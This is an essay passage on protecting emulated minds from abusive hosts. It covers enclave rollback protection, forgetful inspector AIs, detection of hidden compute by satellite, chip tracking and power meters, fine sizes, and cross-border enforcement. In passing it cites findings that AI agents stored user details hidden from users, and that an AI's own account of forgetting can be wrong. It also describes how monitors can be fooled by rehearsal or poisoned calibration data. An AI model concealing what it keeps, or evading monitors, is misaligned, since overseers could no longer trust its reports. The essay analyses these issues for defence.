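The defence is a record of which saved state is the latest. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes systems that compute a fingerprint of the whole saved state, sign it and accept new states only in forward order. If Monday's save is number 41 and Tuesday's is 42, the enclave refuses to load 41 once 42 exists. But it has to learn the latest number from somewhere the host can't reset. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) concludes that, without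 extra hardware, an enclave that relies on its host for storage can't both prevent such resets and recover smoothly from crashes. Several independent machines could keep the record instead, and Keshavarzi and colleagues offer a method that works if not too many of the machines lose their memory too often.

*Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes systems that only detect a rollback (a return to an old state) from systems that can also recover from one. A system that only detects rollbacks will refuse to run the old state, even if the new one no longer exists. A host could then end an instance's life by destroying Tuesday's file, even though restoring Monday's file would have lost only a day. Restoring an old state should therefore be possible, but only with the trustee's approval and a permanent record.

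Numbering the saves doesn't prevent duplicates either. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) notes that tracking versions can stop different versions of a program from running together, but not several instances of the same version. A host could load save 42 on two machines at once, and both would pass the version check. The trustee could prevent this by releasing the key for each save to only one enclave at a time and refusing a second request until the first enclave proves it has stopped. This works only as long as the attestation can be trusted.

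Encryption could also tie the mind state to one chip. Dragonsphere Report mentions physically uncloneable functions, which use tiny manufacturing differences to give a chip an identity that is very hard to duplicate. The chip could derive a key from those differences, so that a file copied to another machine would be useless there. If the chip burned out, the instance couldn't use the file either, so a trustee would still need a backup encrypted under a different key.

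### The power switch

Encryption can limit what a host learns, but it cannot stop the host from cutting the power, slowing the instance down, withholding memory or blocking its messages. Fan and colleagues exclude denial of service from the attacks they defend against. Splitting a mind among several hosts only raises the number that must refuse to run it before it stops.

A backup stored elsewhere can let an instance resume after its host shuts it down. If the host has to send a trustee an encrypted record of changes every hour, and the trustee already holds an earlier full copy, the instance would lose at most an hour of memories. The trustee could notice a missing record and start looking for a new host. But someone must pay for the second machine, and every backup is another copy that someone could steal. Someone other than the host must also always have the current key, or the backup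 would be unreadable when the instance needed it.

### Attackers, defenders and owners

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger from brain emulation depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if the owners of computing time can generally prevent its theft, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if stealing it is easy. Anyone who broke into enough computers could run large numbers of emulated workers or strategists on other people's machines.

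"Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" tentatively favours developing emulation openly because it sees some reason to think that computers can be secured. In a 2015 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Peter Eckersley, who co-wrote the paper, said that engineers could build computers "encrypted all the way down", but that nobody did because such systems were less convenient to use. Manufacturers now sell enclaves that reduce performance by a few per cent, which partly addresses the inconvenience. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 are evidence against the view that computers can be secured.

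Eckersley and Sandberg are mainly concerned with human safety, and their argument applies only partly to emulated minds. Strong defences would protect an instance from thieves and leave fewer hijacked computers on which to run stolen copies. But a legitimate host doesn't need to steal computing time. If every owner could perfectly secure their own machines, the world might be peaceful for humans, but each instance could still be at the mercy of the machine's owner, and the same defences could keep inspectors out.

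Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. But an early start could mean that the first emulated minds run on chips that, according to their makers, don't protect against the machine's owner.

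## How could abuse inside a private computer be found and punished?

No available hardware reliably keeps its owner out, so the law would have to catch owners who misuse their access to an instance. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison, copy or murder a digital mind inside a computer without anyone else seeing it. They conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers, and they suggest an equivalent of child protective services.

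They also have reasons unrelated to cruelty. Much of a country's wealth might consist of the skills stored in its mind states, which a thief could take in a single act of piracy. Dangerous AIs could hide on private machines. And if most people lived and worked inside computers, ordinary laws on wages and workplace safety would have to apply there too.

The comparison with child protection supports less than Bostrom and Shulman propose. Officials mostly act on reports rather than searching every home for abused children, but an agency that relied on reports would learn of very few hidden instances. Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that can search the whole machine but remembers nothing afterwards.

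### The inspector that forgets

The inspector would be a digital mind. It would enter the computer with full access, report whether criminal activity was taking place, and discard its memories of the inspection. The owner's lawful secrets would never leave the machine. The inspector's source code could be public, so anyone could check how it works.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes an inspection scheme for countries that distrust each other. Each country supplies copies of an emulated mind it trusts, and the copies inspect together. Any inspector can raise the alarm without the others' agreement. Messages home must be short and public so nobody can hide a code in them, and the inspectors regularly return to a saved state. To find abuse of emulated minds, hosts and an association of instances could each supply members of a similar team.

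Engineers have begun to build something similar with today's AI models. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Both give their figures to a model that can answer only "first" or "second" and keeps no memory of them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working prototype that runs such a model inside an enclave. The model could still reveal secrets in its answers, so Duddu and He trained it to resist trick questions and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. Users must still trust the chip's manufacturer, and the system only answers questions about documents and images that people willingly supply. Searching a hostile host's machine for a hidden person would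 be much harder.

A yes-or-no report reveals little if the question never changes. But if an official could choose a new question each time, they could gradually learn almost any secret, just as a host could find an instance's secret minimum wage by testing copies. Legislators should therefore fix the question in advance.

They would also have to decide what happens after a "yes". A court could hardly convict a host on the word of a witness who remembers nothing, but that answer should justify an immediate order against deleting anything, followed by an ordinary search that preserves evidence under a judge's warrant.

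### Who inspects the inspector?

The inspector's assurance that it has forgotten would be weak evidence. *What should AI forget?* (2026) argues that proof of forgetting should come from the system around an AI, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be plausible and wrong. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited commercial AI agents and found that they stored details about users that did not appear in the memory users could see.

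Deleting selected memories may also leave traces. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, removed single exchanges from an AI assistant's memory. An attacker could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange, likely in part because an exchange can influence what the assistant stores later. Restoring the inspector to a state saved before the search, as Shulman suggests, avoids this problem. But someone could still copy the inspector before it is restored, so neither the host nor the government alone should control the machine it runs on.

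Publishing the inspector's source code would help hosts as well as critics. Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can study an open model offline and prepare inputs that fool it. Similarly, a host could run the inspector at home repeatedly, trying different hiding places until it missed the victim. Choosing some of the tests at random on the day of the inspection would make this rehearsal less useful. An inspector that forgets every search also couldn't learn from the tricks it encountered, so its designers would need to learn about them some other way.

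Bostrom and Shulman discuss how rivals might come to trust a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement between them. The rivals could build it together, but this fails if one side can't detect a flaw the other has planted. Or the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side check it, provided the less skilled side can build one. In a dispute between a large host and an association of emulated minds, the association would probably have to design it.

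Shulman's teams also depend on inspectors whose loyalties don't change. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that detecting and eliminating differences in values could be expensive, especially in large groups. He thinks emulated minds would still need enforceable property rights to stop others from enslaving them.

If the inspector is conscious, forgetting harms it too. Losing one afternoon might be acceptable to an inspector who had agreed to it, but a full-time inspector who reverted every evening would keep no new memories for years. An unconscious program would be better if it could do the job.

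Even a perfect inspector can check only the machines it is connected to, so a host could escape inspection by moving its victims to an undeclared computer.

### How small could a hiding place be?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare ways of enforcing international agreements on AI. They divide the task into preventing violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites, and they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the sites get smaller. They find that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Data centres above that size need distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and looks ordinary from outside, and its electricity use would not stand out because millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts.

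The first human emulation might use just enough hardware to be found. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate in their web summary that it would take ten billion billion calculations a second, which would require roughly 10,000 H100 GPUs running at full speed.

If an instance in Hanson's economy costs $10 a year to run and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the whole budget would buy 100 kilowatt-hours, which is a constant 11 watts, about as much as an LED light bulb uses. Ten thousand hidden instances would draw at most 114 kilowatts, about as much as the container. Energy monitoring would therefore work best while emulation was too expensive for small criminals, and would fail as emulation became cheap enough to tempt them. Emulated animals would be hard to find from the start, since Zanichelli and colleagues note that ordinary consumer hardware can already run simulations of the worm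 *C. elegans*.

Other methods don't depend on the size of the building, but each has its own gaps.

| Method | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing large sites and tracking chips | Commercial hosts and most new specialised chips | Older chips, consumer chips and small or foreign sites |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts | Small sites, work spread over many buildings, and sites with their own generators |
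| Audits of logs | Missing or inconsistent records at a declared site | Anything on a machine that keeps no honest log |
| Whistleblowers | Abuse at a site of any size, if someone there knows | A host who works alone or automates everything |
| Private contact with instances | Mistreatment of registered instances | Unregistered instances, and those the host has edited or frightened |
| Tracing sales of work | A firm that sells more work than its registered staff could do | A host that uses the work itself or sells it abroad |

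Chip tracking is promising because very few companies make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million of them to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Their analysis excludes consumer chips, which a host that needed only 11 watts per instance might well use.

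*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment where they have delivered it, but warns that inspectors would struggle to find sites that are underwater or kept very secret. A large secret site could also generate its own power instead of using the electricity grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

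### Can a power meter reveal a hidden instance?

At a declared site, inspectors could attach power meters that the host doesn't control. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computing a host could hide from such a meter. The energy a calculation uses depends on the format of the numbers and on their values. A host can do its declared work using the least energy, claim that it used a method that needs more, and run hidden work on the difference.

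Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because the chip handles simpler numbers twice as fast. The strictest extra checks, which included running the declared work again under the same conditions, lowered the limit to 5.9 per cent. At a site with room for 10,000 instances, that could still be enough hidden capacity to run 590 people.

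Auditing an emulated mind by rerunning its computation would make someone live through the same hours again, a harm that doesn't arise with a language model that feels nothing. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one, so an audit that replayed a month of abuse would repeat the abuse.

The pattern of a chip's electrical current reveals more about its work than its total energy use does. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and flagged any current that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second samples that contained forbidden AI training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would produce over 1,100 false alarms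 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips.

A dishonest host could also spoil the original recording. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that it was failing. Inspectors would therefore have to control the machine while they made the recording.

A probe like this might catch a host running people on a computer it had declared for weather forecasting. It would be much less useful at a site that lawfully runs emulated minds. A willing worker and a captive copy of her doing the same job would draw the same current, so someone would still have to talk to them to find out which was captive.

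### How large must the fine be?

In the example from Overcoming Bias, a host gains $90 a year by enslaving an instance. If the host has a probability p of being caught each year, a fine must exceed 90 ÷ p dollars to remove the expected gain.

| Annual chance of detection | Fine that cancels the gain, per instance-year | For 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $90,000 | $90 million |
| 1% | $9,000 | $9 million |
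| 10% | $900 | $900,000 |
| 50% | $180 | $180,000 |

At a 1 per cent chance, the fine must therefore exceed $9,000 for each instance-year. If coercion also made the instance work longer or harder, the gain and the required fine would both be larger.

This calculation assumes that inspectors can find each year's abuse only during that year. If evidence lasted 20 years and the chance of finding it stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of finding it at some point would be about 18 per cent, and a fine of about $500 would cancel the gain. Records that a host can't alter and a long period for bringing charges would therefore deter abuse even without more frequent inspections.

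But a large fine deters only a host that can pay it. Suppose a company owns $1 million and hides 1,000 instances, which earn it $90,000 a year. The fine would be $9 million, but the company can lose only its $1 million. At a 1 per cent chance of detection, its expected loss is $10,000 a year, so it still expects to gain $80,000. The chance of detection would have to be higher than 1 per cent to deter the company from hiding 112 or more instances, and higher than 9 per cent to deter it from hiding 1,000.

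Owners could make the problem worse by keeping the company poor. In *Human Indignity*, Yampolskiy (2018) imagines a "suicidal corporation" that another company creates to break the law and then dissolve. He also quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who notes that forming a company takes as little as an hour and $70 in some places.

Governments could make directors and investors personally liable, with prison for those who knew about the abuse. They could also require licensed hosts to pay a deposit in advance, but a secret host would never apply for a licence. A refundable deposit on computing hardware would reach more secret hosts, although it would also burden every lawful buyer. Buyers would lose the deposit if they failed to show inspectors what the machine was doing.

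A huge fine could also endanger the victims. A host that expects to lose everything when inspectors arrive may delete the instances to destroy the evidence. The penalty for deletion must therefore be much heavier than the penalty for captivity, and a host that hands over its victims unharmed should get a substantially lighter penalty.

Even a fine that should deter abuse in theory may not free captives soon. With a 1 per cent chance of detection each year, a hidden host would avoid discovery for 100 years on average. A captive running at a thousand times human speed would experience 100,000 years in that time.

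### What would a rescued instance need?

Suppose inspectors find 1,000 unauthorised copies of Ruth, the emulated engineer, who have been forced to work for ten years. The inspectors must cut off the host's access while keeping the power on, then move the copies to an independent host, as with any stolen copy. Each copy would also need a separate legal identity, because the original Ruth still uses hers.

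At a wage of $100 a year, less $10 for running costs, each copy is owed $900 in back pay. That would run her for 90 years at full speed, but it only returns what the host took. Each copy should also receive damages for captivity, deception and pain, and some might need long-term care or repairs to undo editing. Ruth has a claim of her own if the host exposed her secrets or used her copies to take her customers.

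When a host can't pay everything it owes, its money should go first to moving the copies and keeping them running, then to back pay and damages, and last to the fine. If a government collected its $9 million fine first from a company with $1 million, the victims would get nothing. A levy on hosts could cover any shortfall.

Ordinary remedies for theft would not work well, because a thief ordered to return a mind state could keep an identical copy. Inspectors might find a copy, but searching one building would not prove that there isn't another elsewhere. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of methods for checking whether AI models have forgotten data, describes a similar difficulty when operators control the records and can prepare a model to pass the test.

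A court order would therefore have to stay in force after the rescue. It should require the thief to say under oath who received copies, to allow inspections for years, and to pay automatically if another copy appears, unless there is evidence that it came from someone else. The court should never return a running copy to Ruth, or to her lawful host, as if the copy were the painting.

### If the computer is abroad

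Sending a mind state to another country could take weeks, but the host can do it before anyone suspects a crime. LoPucki describes how a company run by an algorithm could escape a country's courts by copying itself into a new jurisdiction and then dissolving in the old one. If it had copies in three countries, seizing one would not affect the others. A host could do the same with captive instances. If the courts could collect from foreign hosts only one time in ten, the fine in the 1 per cent example would have to rise from $9,000 to $90,000.

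Existing treaties would help only a little. Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, so a host would usually be safe from extradition in a country that treats instances as property. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets one country ask another to preserve stored data quickly, but preserving a captive's data does not stop the abuse or keep her running.

The Hague Convention on child abduction is a closer model, because it requires countries to return abducted children promptly to the country where they normally live. But a copy that a thief starts abroad has never lived anywhere else. She should be able to choose a safe country rather than go automatically to the country where the thief stole the mind state.

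Cross-border enforcement would need an agreement that instances can be victims, a fast procedure for securing them, and inspectors whom both countries accept. Shulman warns that rules on emulated minds could be costly enough to shift economic and military power towards countries without such rules, and that countries with rules might then abandon them.

Members of the agreement could refuse to sell chips to uncooperative countries or to buy work done there. The United States already bans imports made with forced labour, but that law covers goods, and a captive bookkeeper's work would arrive as a file. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how rival countries would check each other's enforcement and what should happen when one finds a violation.

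### Would universal inspection be worse than the abuse?

A government that could inspect every computer would have a power no government has had before, and using it would mean searching people who aren't suspected of anything. People's computers hold their letters, medical records, unfinished thoughts and plans to vote against the government. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual compares a computer to a closed container, such as a briefcase, which officials generally can't open without legal authority. *What's Old Is New Again*, from the U.S. National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, argues that files on a hard drive are private papers and that police normally need a warrant to search them.

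Emulated minds would have even more to fear from inspections, because searching an instance's computer could mean reading her mind. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that regulators may also need to monitor the private thoughts of advanced AIs, which could create and abuse other minds inside their own.

Inspection could also be used against the people it was meant to protect. The inspector reports whatever the government defines as a crime. In a country where an instance belongs to its host, even an honest inspector would report a fugitive as stolen property. Shulman acknowledges that copied officials could watch every citizen individually and create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Anyone who stole the inspector's access could also enter every mind in the country.

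Even without bad intentions, false accusations could overwhelm the system. Suppose 1,000 of a billion computers hold captives, and the inspector finds them all but wrongly accuses one innocent owner in 1,000. It would accuse about a million innocent people, and only about one accusation in 1,000 would be correct.

The inspector that forgets best answers part of this objection, because no official would learn an innocent person's secrets. But it does not limit what a government may define as a crime, and someone could still steal or misuse the inspector's access. Some people would also object to the search itself. Bostrom and Shulman suggest elsewhere that an AI could violate someone's privacy just by thinking about them, and if so, forgetting afterward would not prevent the violation.

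Inspecting a copy of the machine elsewhere would not avoid the problem. Kerr (2010) asks whether the US Constitution limits when police can copy a computer's files, even if they keep the copies unopened. If the files include a mind state, the police would be holding a copy of a person, and opening it might mean starting her.

Another reply is that inspectors need to search only hardware able to run a mind. That would rule out phones and home computers as long as a human emulation needed thousands of chips, but if an instance needed only 11 watts, almost any computer would be open to search.

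One small computer might hold thousands of captives, far more than any private home. This is the strongest argument for universal inspection, and it would justify quick warrants and severe penalties. It does not justify searching every mind, particularly when the same power could be used to return fugitives to their hosts.

Routine inspection is easier to justify for companies that choose to host other people for money, much as restaurants accept visits from food inspectors. Even at these companies, inspectors should check the logs and speak privately with the instances before anyone reads a mind state. Before allowing a search of a private computer, a judge should require specific evidence, such as unexplained sales of work or a report from someone who has seen a captive. An instance living alone on her own machine should have at least the protection a human has at home. These limits would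 leave some captives undiscovered, and the number would probably grow as hardware became cheaper.
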